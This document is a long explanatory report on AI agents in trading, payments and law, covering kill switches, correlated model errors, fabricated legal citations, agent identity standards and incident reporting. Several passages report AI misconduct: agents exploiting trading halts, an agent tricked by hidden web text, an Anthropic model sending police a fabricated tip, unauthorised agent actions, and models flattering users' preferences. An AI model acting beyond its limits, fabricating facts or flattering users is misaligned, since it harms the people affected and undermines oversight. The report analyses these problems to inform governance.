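Brunnermeier worries that agents could learn to exploit trading pauses. For example, if a 7% fall halts trading, an agent that sees a 6% fall may rush to sell before the halt and so help cause it. An agent might also trigger a halt deliberately to lock out its rivals. A pause gives people time to think, but that doesn't help much if they can't understand what they are looking at.

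A kill switch that turned off every trading agent would be more dangerous. Suppose a bank has bought €100 million of shares and its agent is halfway through selling matching contracts to protect against a fall in their price. If the switch stops the agent then, half of the position is unprotected, and most of the firms that might have traded with the bank have stopped trading too. Brunnermeier compares this to shutting down electronic payments and expecting cash to replace them overnight. If nobody dares to use the switch, having it gives regulators false confidence.

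He therefore favours dividing the market into a slow venue with simple orders for people and a fast one dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, regulators could turn it off and let essential trading move to the slow one. Human traders would also keep practising in the slow venue, so there would still be people who knew how to run it. Dividing the market would leave fewer buyers and sellers in each venue in normal times, which usually makes trading more expensive.

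Keeping the fast and slow venues apart would be difficult. Anyone allowed to trade in both could buy in the cheaper venue and sell in the more expensive one, which would carry a crash from the fast venue to the slow one within seconds. If nobody could trade in both, prices might drift apart, and investors would complain about getting the worse price. Regulators would also have to stop people in the slow venue from entering trades that an agent recommended. The idea seems more practical for a few essential markets, such as government bonds, than for all markets.

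Central banks face a related problem, because they read market prices while traders try to predict what the central banks will do. Brunnermeier argues that AI gives traders the advantage, since agents can learn from decades of a central bank's speeches and minutes, while the central bank can't see how the agents decide. Traders could then take risks that force it to rescue them. He therefore prefers simple, strict rules to finely tuned ones. He also thinks deliberate vagueness about rescues would stop working, because agents would find any hidden pattern. In his view, only genuine randomness within announced limits would remain unpredictable. However, a central bank would probably struggle to justify to depositors a random decision not to rescue their bank.

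### Many agents acting alike

Agents don't have to be brilliant to cause trouble if enough of them make the same mistake. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly rejects 5% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three reject the same good borrower is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%,

or 1 in 8,000. If all three use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 20. Each lender's error rate looks the same as before, so none of them would notice. Real lenders' mistakes are already related, since they use similar credit records, but a shared model would make this worse.

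Mills warns that similar models could also lead firms to withdraw services from the same customers or to amplify a market movement together. Supervisors who examine one firm at a time may miss this, so he recommends that the FCA use its own AI tools to monitor patterns across firms.

Customers' agents could act together too. Imagine a bank with 500,000 savers who hold €4,000 each, and suppose that 20% of them use agents built on the same model. If those agents all read the same worrying news story and move the money,

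500,000 × 20% × €4,000 = €400 million

could leave before any employee has finished reading it. People can already start a run quickly with ordinary phones. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. Senator Ruben Gallego told a Senate hearing that agents looking for risk could set off a run that "could really cripple our economy".

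The evidence that agents will move together is mixed. Brunnermeier cites 2025 research by Anand and colleagues in which simple programs that learn by trial and error coordinated more than language models, which behaved unpredictably and differently from one another. Two agents on the same model may also have different instructions. But a blind spot in the model or a failure at its provider would affect every agent that uses it. Brunnermeier recommends that regulators require some variety in how trading agents work. He also wants stress tests of whether banks could switch models and keep critical services running if a widely used model failed or disappeared.

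### Before an agent moves money unreviewed

Suppose the landlord's bank wants to offer its business customers an agent that pays their invoices without anyone approving each payment. It would make 20,000 payments a day, averaging €1,000. The senior manager responsible for payments doesn't need to know how the language model works. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* summarises a law firm's advice to document what each tool may do, which data and systems it can reach and which decisions need a person. She should also be able to recognise a bad answer:

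| What she needs to know | An answer that should delay the launch |
|---|---|
| Which limits does the payment system itself enforce? | "We told the agent never to pay more than €5,000" |
| How much could leave before someone stops it? | "Mistakes cost €2,000 a day on average" |
| Which payments could the bank get back? | "Customers can always complain" |
| Who challenged the design, and could they have stopped it? | "The vendor has tested it thoroughly" |
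| What can change without the bank's consent? | "The model improves all the time" |
| How will customers pay if the agent is off? | "We would restart it" |

The second question matters most after Knight. Suppose the bank's systems can send 500 payments a minute of up to €5,000 each, and staff need 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop it. The most that could leave is

500 × €5,000 × 20 = €50 million.

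The agent normally pays out €2 million an hour over a ten-hour day, so the bank could block total payments above €3 million in any 60 minutes. That would cut the worst case from €50 million to €3 million without anyone having to understand the fault.

The limit won't catch a fraudster who stays below it, so she also needs people who understand payments. A common fraud is an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and announces new bank details shortly before a large invoice is due. A novice, or an agent, may see a familiar name, a correct invoice number and the expected amount. An experienced payments clerk would phone the supplier on the number already in the bank's files. The bank would need about 30,000 test payments without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the agent pays the wrong account less than once in 10,000 payments. Even that many tests would prove little if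 none of them involved an attempt to deceive the agent.

She could reasonably let the agent make small payments to accounts the customer has paid before. The first payment to any new account should wait until someone has phoned the supplier, even if the agent reports that the details are certainly right.

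## Law: delegating advice, drafting and legal acts

A payments clerk can confirm a supplier's change of bank with one phone call, but a lawyer has no equally simple way to check an AI draft. Even if every case it cites is real, the draft may omit the one that would have won. The lawyer at least knows the field, and a regulator can discipline her for carelessness. Many other people now deploy agents that sign contracts or reject claims, and they may not think of this as legal work.

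### What lawyers owe when they use AI

Lawyers generally have to be competent, supervise whoever works for them, avoid misleading the court, and correct their own false statements to it. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules most US states have adopted in some form, applied these duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what her particular tool can and can't do, but she doesn't have to become an expert in AI. If she charges by the hour, she may bill for the time she spent checking a draft but not for the hours the tool saved. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that the opinion calls on managing lawyers to set clear policies but gives no number for how much checking is enough, since that depends on the tool and the task.

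The leading English ruling is the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Frederick Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed a decision against him. His barrister cited a nonexistent case, *El Gendi*, using a citation number that belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports five fictitious citations in total, which the solicitors called "minor citation errors". The first judge couldn't establish whether AI had produced them, but he referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, which cover expenses caused by a lawyer's misconduct.

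Two senior judges then considered the case together with another, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's research and 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. They held that a lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. She has the same duty when she relies on somebody else's research, including a trainee's. Managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical steps to make sure their colleagues comply, and courts will ask in future cases whether they did.

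The judges added that public criticism alone will rarely be a sufficient response to fake material. But New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that neither lawyer faced contempt proceedings. Contempt requires a lawyer to know that the material is false or to lack an honest belief that it is true, so carelessness isn't enough.

Courts and regulators have added to these duties in 2026 without agreeing on one rule. According to Mills & Reeve, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July statement lists failing to be open with clients about AI as one way a professional can be negligent. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a US state that changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities in a filing exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify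 their use of AI but decided against it. In April, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product made for the profession, the Sixth Circuit warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. Firms therefore need to do more than ban ChatGPT.

Judges make the same mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose law clerk used AI to draft an order blocking a state law on teaching. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, made up part of the law's text and quoted declarations from fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical, but in October the Fifth Circuit took the case away from him. The opponent and the judge can catch an invented case in a brief before it does much harm, but an order that relies on one can bind people immediately.

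### How common are invented citations?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps the most widely used list of court cases involving material invented by AI. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He finds them through tips, searches and automated extraction from court records. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He doesn't try to count every fake citation, so the list misses those that nobody noticed and those in cases that settled before a decision. It covers the United States best because American court records are easier to get.

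The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Some of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older. The recent figures will probably rise a little as he finds more. About 60% of all the cases he has found date from 2026, so the fall is from a high level.

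Charlotin gives most of the credit to better models. This fits an analysis, reported in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, in which new models almost never made up academic sources. The analysis is not peer-reviewed, and fabricated references in published papers have still increased since 2023, perhaps because many people use older models.

Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which reached 100 entries in October. People without a lawyer make up 64% of its entries and lawyers 18% (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee warns that these shares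 don't show which group errs more often, because nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI. For the same reason, no one can turn any of these counts into an error rate. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Some lawyers may not realise they are using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The case reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search.

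Penalties vary widely. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided on 3 June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years. Charlotin's entry for what appears to be an earlier stage of the case lists two invented decisions and two false quotations, so there were fairly few errors. The lawyers' response made things worse. They filed a motion to correct the errors without disclosing that they had used AI or apologising, and the court wrote that a lighter penalty might have been warranted if they had done both. It told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and disclose its source. By Vaquill's count, the median amount in American cases with a dollar figure is $3,000, so for most lawyers the suspension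 would hurt far more than the fine.

### Checking 30 citations

Suppose the landlord's law firm has an AI agent draft an argument that cites 30 cases. Confirming that they exist takes a junior lawyer about five minutes each:

30 × 5 minutes = 150 minutes, or two and a half hours.

Software can now do most of the work of checking legal citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. A lawyer who files an invented American case today has skipped this check, even though it costs almost nothing.

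The other checks take longer. The times below are invented, apart from the five minutes already assumed, but the order is realistic:

| Question | Time for 30 cases | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 2.5 hours by hand, minutes with software | *El Gendi* |
| Has a later court overturned it? | 1 hour with a paid service | A real case that is no longer good law |
| Does it support the point? | 10 hours, at 20 minutes of reading each | A real case that decided something else |
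| Has the draft left out a better case, or one that hurts the client? | 15 hours, the length of the original research | The argument that would have won |

The last check is the only one that can't start from the draft, so the junior has to search the law herself, which is the work the firm meant to delegate. A firm that skips this check saves 15 hours but will probably never learn what it missed, because a judge who rejects a weak argument seldom explains which stronger one was available.

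*Ayinde* also involved an error of the middling kind. The barrister wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the section uses the word "may". Someone who checked only the case names would have missed this, though it was arguably the more important mistake.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in Charlotin's database. Fabricated citations made up 53% of them, misrepresented real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The list has no category for strong cases that a draft omitted, because courts can hardly record omissions they haven't noticed. Better models and automatic lookups will reduce fabricated citations, so the number of recorded errors could fall while errors that are harder to detect increase.

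The duty of candour doesn't deal well with omissions either. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases "of which the lawyer is aware", including those that hurt their client. A solicitor who does the research herself will often find the unhelpful case and have to disclose it. If she leaves the research to an agent that omits the case, she isn't aware of it and has nothing to disclose. She may still have broken her duty to be competent, but the client or the regulator would first have to find the missing case.

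### How good is AI at legal work?

The Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which the legal software company Harvey published in May 2026, is one of the more demanding tests of legal AI. It has more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of practice and over 75,000 marking criteria written by experts. Earlier tests mostly required a single answer or a reading of one contract, while LAB's tasks are closer to the assignments a firm would give a junior lawyer (LawNext, 2026). In the first results, the leading models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks (Baruo, 2026, *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*).

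That sounds worse than it is, because a task counted as complete only if the work met every criterion. There are about 62 criteria per task, so an agent that met each one 96% of the time, with unrelated misses, would complete only

0.96⁶² ≈ 8% of the tasks.

Its typical draft would have two or three faults in 62 points. Such a draft is useful to a lawyer who can find the faults but dangerous to someone who can't. Developers have released stronger models since May, so the score is probably higher now.

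Results on narrower tasks are better. New Market Pitch's *Is Harvey better than a lawyer today?* cites a test in which Harvey's product scored 72.1% at summarising documents and lawyers scored 50.3%. Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering did less well. They hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 article that UNC Law Library cites, though the article tested older products. Hicks reports that in newer research by Harvey, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer who knows the client would notice these mistakes, but the client probably wouldn't.

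### When the deployer isn't a lawyer

A landlord's AI agent changes people's legal position when it orders repairs and answers complaints, as well as when it writes court papers, which few landlords would let software do without reading the result. Before the agent acts, someone on the landlord's staff has to know which legal rules its actions trigger.

The agent can bind the landlord to a contract, so the landlord needs to know what kinds of promise the agent might make. Suppose the agent buys a boiler for €4,000, under its €5,000 limit, and accepts a maintenance plan at €90 a month for five years. The plan adds €5,400 (60 × €90), bringing the landlord's total commitment to €9,400. A payment limit doesn't prevent this because it covers only the money paid today. A contract professional would have told the agent never to accept automatic renewals or terms longer than a year.

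An official who refuses someone a benefit has to know what the law counts as entitlement, and what reasons and appeal rights it gives that person. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a fixed formula rather than AI, but it is a warning about getting entitlement wrong. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, if a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the formula gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have been working while she claimed. The law required the government to use her actual income for each fortnight. The scheme wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. Government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before it began, but it went ahead anyway.

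EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects. The AI Act classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, but the duties for such systems won't apply until December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act covers systems whose outputs are used within the EU, so a vendor based elsewhere can't assume it is exempt.

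**Dismissing a complaint.** In most short leases in England, the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 makes the landlord repair the pipes, whatever the tenancy agreement says. If the agreement makes the tenant responsible for all leaks, an agent that reads only the agreement would wrongly reject her complaint about a burst pipe. Since October 2025, social landlords have also had to make emergency hazards safe within 24 hours. A complaint may also be the start of a legal claim. If the tenant mentions that damp is making her disabled son ill, a polite refusal could become evidence of discrimination.

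Before an AI agent enters another firm's system, its deployer needs to know whether that firm allows it. A customer's password may not be enough, as Perplexity found in its dispute with Amazon. If a plumber gives a landlord's AI agent his login to a supplier's ordering site, the landlord should read the supplier's terms before the agent uses the login.

People can also fail to see that legal rules apply to a document. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother. He asked for a statement that would bring the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The statement was supposed to convey what the mother herself had to say. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

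### Can the agent supply the legal knowledge?

A language model has been trained on far more law than any repairs manager has read, so it seems natural to let the agent decide whether its own actions are legal. It would probably have identified the problem with the tenancy agreement if asked. On most small matters, its answer is likely to be better than the manager's guess.

The agent still can't replace a person who knows the law, partly because the manager can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If a solicitor gives wrong advice, her client can sue her, and she has insurance. If an agent wrongly tells the landlord that it may ignore a complaint, the landlord can recover its losses only if its contract with the vendor allows it, and a court won't normally excuse the landlord for misunderstanding the law. The instructions may also bias the answer. The analysis reported by UA.News found that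 newer models approve of users' preferences more often than older ones did, so an agent told to keep compensation low may too often find that a complaint has no basis.

A better arrangement is to have a lawyer write the legal limits once and let the agent apply them. Suppose she spends 40 hours at €200 an hour deciding which terms the agent may accept and which complaints must go to a person, such as any that mention a disability, a child's health or a court. That costs €8,000, or about two cents a request if the agent handles 365,000 requests a year. The agent may also use its own legal knowledge to flag messages that the lawyer's list missed. It should be able to send a person additional cases, but never to hold back those the list requires it to send. The lawyer has to revise the list when the law changes.

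### People who get no legal help

This caution has a downside, because many people who might use AI have no lawyer to turn to instead. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

Take 100 tenants who are each owed €800. A lawyer would charge €1,000, so nobody hires one. Ten tenants sue by themselves and six win. Now a €30 AI service appears, 60 tenants sue, and 36 win:

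| | Won | Service fees | Court fees lost (€80 per defeat) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | €4,800 | €0 | €320 | €4,480 |
| AI service | €28,800 | €1,800 | €1,920 | €25,080 |

The tenants as a group are much better off with the service, even though they win no more often than they did alone and even if some of its drafts would get a lawyer disciplined. The same is probably true of most small money claims, where people would otherwise usually give up.

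The case for such services is weaker where a mistake is permanent. Some of the 24 tenants who lost may have had good claims that the service spoiled, and a person who has lost once usually can't sue again over the same thing. A tenant loses €800 through such an error, but an asylum seeker could lose her safety, or a parent his children. Bad filings also make work for the opponent, who has to answer them, and the judge, who has to read them. Self-represented people already account for most of the known invented citations. They are also the least able to tell whether a real case supports their argument, so a free citation checker would help them only with the easiest part, which is checking that the case exists.

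### Garfield, an AI law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At launch it charged £2 for a polite reminder letter.

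The regulator accepted several limits on the system. It can't propose case law, which rules out the most common error in Charlotin's database. The client must approve each step before the system takes it, so it hardly counts as an AI agent in the sense used here. Named solicitors are accountable for what it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The firm's solicitor co-founder at first read every document himself but planned to move to checking samples.

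He could hardly have gone on reading everything for a £2 fee, which would cover only two minutes of a solicitor's time at £60 an hour. Supervision therefore has to come mostly from the software's design, and debt recovery suits this well. Software can check the name, sum and due date in a letter against the invoice and calculate the interest by a fixed rule. The client knows whether the customer has paid, and the solicitors know what the court requires, so together they can judge nearly everything in an ordinary claim.

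Client approval is a weaker safeguard when the difficulty is legal. A café owner can confirm that a bill is unpaid, but she can't judge whether the customer's complaint about the food gives him a defence. The service needs to recognise such disputes and pass them to a solicitor, and its authorisation doesn't show how reliably it does so. The regulator would need to know how many claims fail because of paperwork errors, and what happens to the people claimed against, some of whom may pay debts they don't owe because they are afraid of court.

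A similar service for tenants would be harder to build. An unpaid invoice is usually enough to show what is owed, while a claim for furniture damaged by a leak may depend on when the landlord learned of the leak and how quickly it should have acted. An authorised firm could still let AI collect the photographs, set out the dates and draft the first letter for a few euros, and keep its solicitors' time for tenants whose landlords dispute the claim.

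## Whether adoption is outrunning the institutions it depends on

Most AI agents are deployed without anything like the approval, named solicitors and insurance that Garfield needed. How much this matters depends on what such arrangements achieve.

Suppose a tenant reports a leak and the landlord's AI agent books a plumber for that evening. An hour later a second AI agent, claiming to act for the tenant, moves the visit to next week. The ceiling comes down overnight, and the tenant says she never asked for the change. Someone has to find out who was behind the second agent, which requires records from both agents. If the fault lies in a popular product, other landlords need to hear about it. An insurer has to have priced the risk, a court or ombudsman has to decide who pays, and someone with the right training has to work out what went wrong. If the landlord switches off its agent in the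 meantime, people have to handle the next day's 1,000 requests.

A supporting institution is any body, rule or routine that performs one of these seven functions. Adoption outruns these institutions when people hand work to AI agents before anyone can perform the functions needed if that work goes wrong.

### Finding out whose agent it was

Agents often act under a person's login or one that several agents share, so the landlord's log may show only that "the tenant" moved the appointment. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, has noticed people sharing too many of their credentials with their agents. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them.

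NIST has been working on this since February 2026, when it launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which combines voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on how agents prove their identity. The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and received more than 600 responses. NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. Each agent should have an identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. In the landlord's case, the booking system could then identify the agent separately from the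 person behind it, and check that the agent has permission to read appointments but not to move them.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to run demonstrations and then publish a practice guide. Blycha and colleagues add that today's protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the right to give that permission.

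Congress has several bills on the subject. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would have NIST write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it and cutting off its access (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Some of the bill's supporters would gain business from it, including Infoblox, which sells internet naming services and praised the bill for building on the domain name system.

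Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would go further and require companies that provide shopping agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove them from the register for breaking the rules. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, they would also have to keep auditable records in real time and act in the customer's interest. The bill covers agents that consumers use on large online platforms, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that reschedules a plumber's visit.

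Blycha and colleagues, who propose a registry of their own, compare several other schemes. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach's has three tiers, modelled on company law:

| Tier | What the deployer supplies | What a flooded tenant would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Enough to get the agent a unique identifier | She can say which agent it was |
| Standard | The agent's function, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy | She knows whom to claim from |
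| Full | A bond and a procedure for disputes | Money is set aside for her claim |

Deployers would have a reason to register because the standard tier gives them some legal protection. But a register would mostly list people who are willing to be identified, and the anonymous owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh would probably not have registered. Registration would stop such agents only if websites and payment systems refused unregistered ones, and few will do that while most legitimate agents are also unregistered. Governments could get around this by requiring registration for a few services first, such as payments. The EU AI Act's register covers only high-risk systems, and Blycha and colleagues found no digital identity framework in force anywhere that extends to agents.

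### Records, incident reports and prices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. The agencies recommend that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, tell anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share both incidents and near misses with the government. They define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that compromises the limits or human oversight its operator set.

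That definition works better for laboratories than for landlords. If the tenant's agent moved the visit on its own initiative, against its limits, the incident might qualify. If hidden text on a web page tricked the agent into moving it, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so the definition would exclude it. The landlord's usual error, ranking a leak as routine, doesn't bypass any control, so it wouldn't count even if the leak brought down a ceiling.

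In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices also neglect the outsiders whom agents harm. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days. In another, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. He has a product to sell, but the delays are a fair measure of how well reporting works even at companies that study their agents closely.

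Aviation has a system for reporting mistakes that deployers of AI agents elsewhere lack. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes the names and looks for patterns. The regulator usually waives penalties for inadvertent violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The landlord has no similar place to report that its agent treats drips as less serious than they are, and it has a good reason to keep quiet, since a tenant's lawyer could use the report.

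Insurers need the same information to price the risk, and deployers often don't have it either. IT-Online reports that only 37% of the more than 3,200 executives IBM surveyed in Europe and the Middle East had a formal, board-reviewed figure for the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance.

### Disputes, trained people and a human fallback

Courts are in the best condition of these institutions because they existed before agents did. The *Moffatt* tribunal needed no new statute to order Air Canada to pay. Courts have more difficulty with evidence and with cases that old rules cover only by accident. Biometric Update reports that the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told an authentication conference that credit card rules now protect people whose agents make fraudulent purchases. A person who paid by bank transfer would have much less protection. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example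 of a customer who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than she expected. Warner's bill doesn't settle whether she, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should pay the difference.

Regulators can act when no single customer would sue, but they have little experience with agents. According to Forkast, the FTC's 20 AI cases have recovered $51 million, mostly over misleading marketing rather than anything an agent did on its own.

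Training and licensing are still organised around the professions that existed before AI agents. In Britain, an engineer who repairs a boiler must be on the Gas Safe Register, but a person who approves an agent's decision that a reported smell of gas isn't urgent needs no qualification. It would make more sense to extend existing licences to decisions that depend on the same knowledge than to require a licence for everyone who oversees an agent, since most agents do nothing so dangerous.

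The human fallback is probably the least developed function. Financial firms in the EU must have exit strategies for technology services that support their critical functions, but they can meet this requirement by moving to another vendor, whose agent may run on the same model. Landlords have no such duty. Congress is considering a bill that, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut a model down completely, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. Such an order might be necessary, but it would also stop every agent running on that model, including the landlord's, perhaps without notice.

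### What the surveys show

Most of the figures people quote to show that institutions lag behind adoption come from companies that sell a remedy. IBM and OneTrust both sell software for governing AI, and *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OneTrust's survey. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Avanade, a technology consultancy. EY, which sells consulting and audits, published two surveys in 2026, covered in *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (EY, 2026) and *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026).

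| Survey | Who answered | Sign of a lag | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, October | 3,200+ executives, Europe and Middle East | 56% press ahead when deployment outpaces governance, and about a third wait | They say they stay within agreed risk limits |
| Avanade, November | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | More than half say their AI can act without routine review or approval | It counts chatbots and older automation as well as agents |
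| EY, September | 202 decision-makers at large US public companies | 47% had bypassed governance to meet a deadline | Once is enough to count |
| EY, December | 1,754 business and government leaders | 99% had a problem or near miss with an agent | It includes errors that a control blocked, and EY didn't measure severity |
| OneTrust, September | Companies at various stages of adoption | 40% encourage agents while controls are still developing | Another 47% say the controls are in place |

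A company's commercial interest affects which questions it asks and which number it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. The clearest example is the 99% figure, which counts it as a "near miss" when a payment system rejects an agent's €6,000 order because the limit is €5,000, even though the system worked properly. IBM's finding that executives don't agree on who is accountable is also weaker than it sounds. Only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, but a company that has named its head of operations instead may have an equally clear arrangement.

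In EY's December survey, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them start financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Only 65% could halt an agent immediately. Among the large US companies in EY's September survey, 98% had a formal AI policy, but 26% couldn't detect unauthorised agents on their systems. Executives have little reason to invent such an admission, and the true share may be higher because companies don't know about the agents they have missed.

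Other evidence suggests that many companies are cautious. PYMNTS's *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology* reports that 89% of large US companies use agentic AI, but that 78% would limit agents to reading company directories and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval. This 20% is hard to reconcile with EY's 41%. A company may have one agent that signs contracts and forty that only search documents, and its answer will depend on which the respondent thinks of. The US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of every size, has consistently found much less use of AI than surveys of large companies have. McKinsey's surveys separate companies that are trying agents out from those that have scaled them, while a question about "using agents" combines the two.

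The surveys therefore suggest that a substantial minority of firms already let agents sign and pay, while the means to trace, report and insure what those agents do are mostly voluntary, unfinished or absent. The surveys don't show that most firms delegate recklessly, but this minority can do a lot of damage, and other firms will copy what it does.

### How a lag does harm

The most direct harm is that losses stay with people who can't recover them, and this also changes what the landlord does. Reading the messages that mention water costs it €281 a day and averts €2,400 of damage. If every injured tenant recovered her loss, the landlord would save far more than it spent. If only one in ten does, because the others can't get the log or can't afford an expert, the same reading saves the landlord

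10% × €2,400 = €240 a day,

which is less than it costs. A landlord that looks only at its own accounts will stop reading the messages, and more ceilings will fall.

Without incident reports, the same error can also repeat across many firms before anyone sees a pattern. Suppose an update makes the vendor's agent treat a particular description of a gas smell as routine, and that description appears in one request in 20,000. A landlord with 1,000 requests a day will see the error about once every 20 days and will probably think it a fluke. Across the vendor's 40 customers, it will happen about twice a day. If they all reported to one place, someone could spot the problem within a week. Otherwise, after 20 days, each landlord will have seen only about one of the 40 cases.

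Competition can then put careful firms at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies bid to manage the same estate, and only one has staff read the messages about water, which adds about €103,000 a year to its price. Neither company has to publish its error rate, so the owner can compare only their prices and chooses the less careful one. Similar pressure exists inside companies. In a study of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers answer for AI systems they don't fully control. CIO Dive reports that four in five executives in the study felt pressure from their chief executive to transform the business with AI, and that 70% said teams were deploying it faster than the IT department could track.

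Dependence develops more slowly, and it can make an off switch useless. In the first month, the landlord's clerks still work there, and stopping the agent costs only their wages. Two years later they have left, and replacing them would take three months. Suppose that without anyone to sort the requests, 40 tenants a day would each suffer €800 of damage, or €32,000 a day in total. An update then raises the agent's errors from 5 to 20 a day, which costs tenants €16,000 a day. The landlord can stop the agent within a minute, but that would double the damage, so it leaves the agent running. The 65% of organisations that told EY they could halt an agent immediately may not all be able to do so without causing more damage.

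### Three views of what to do

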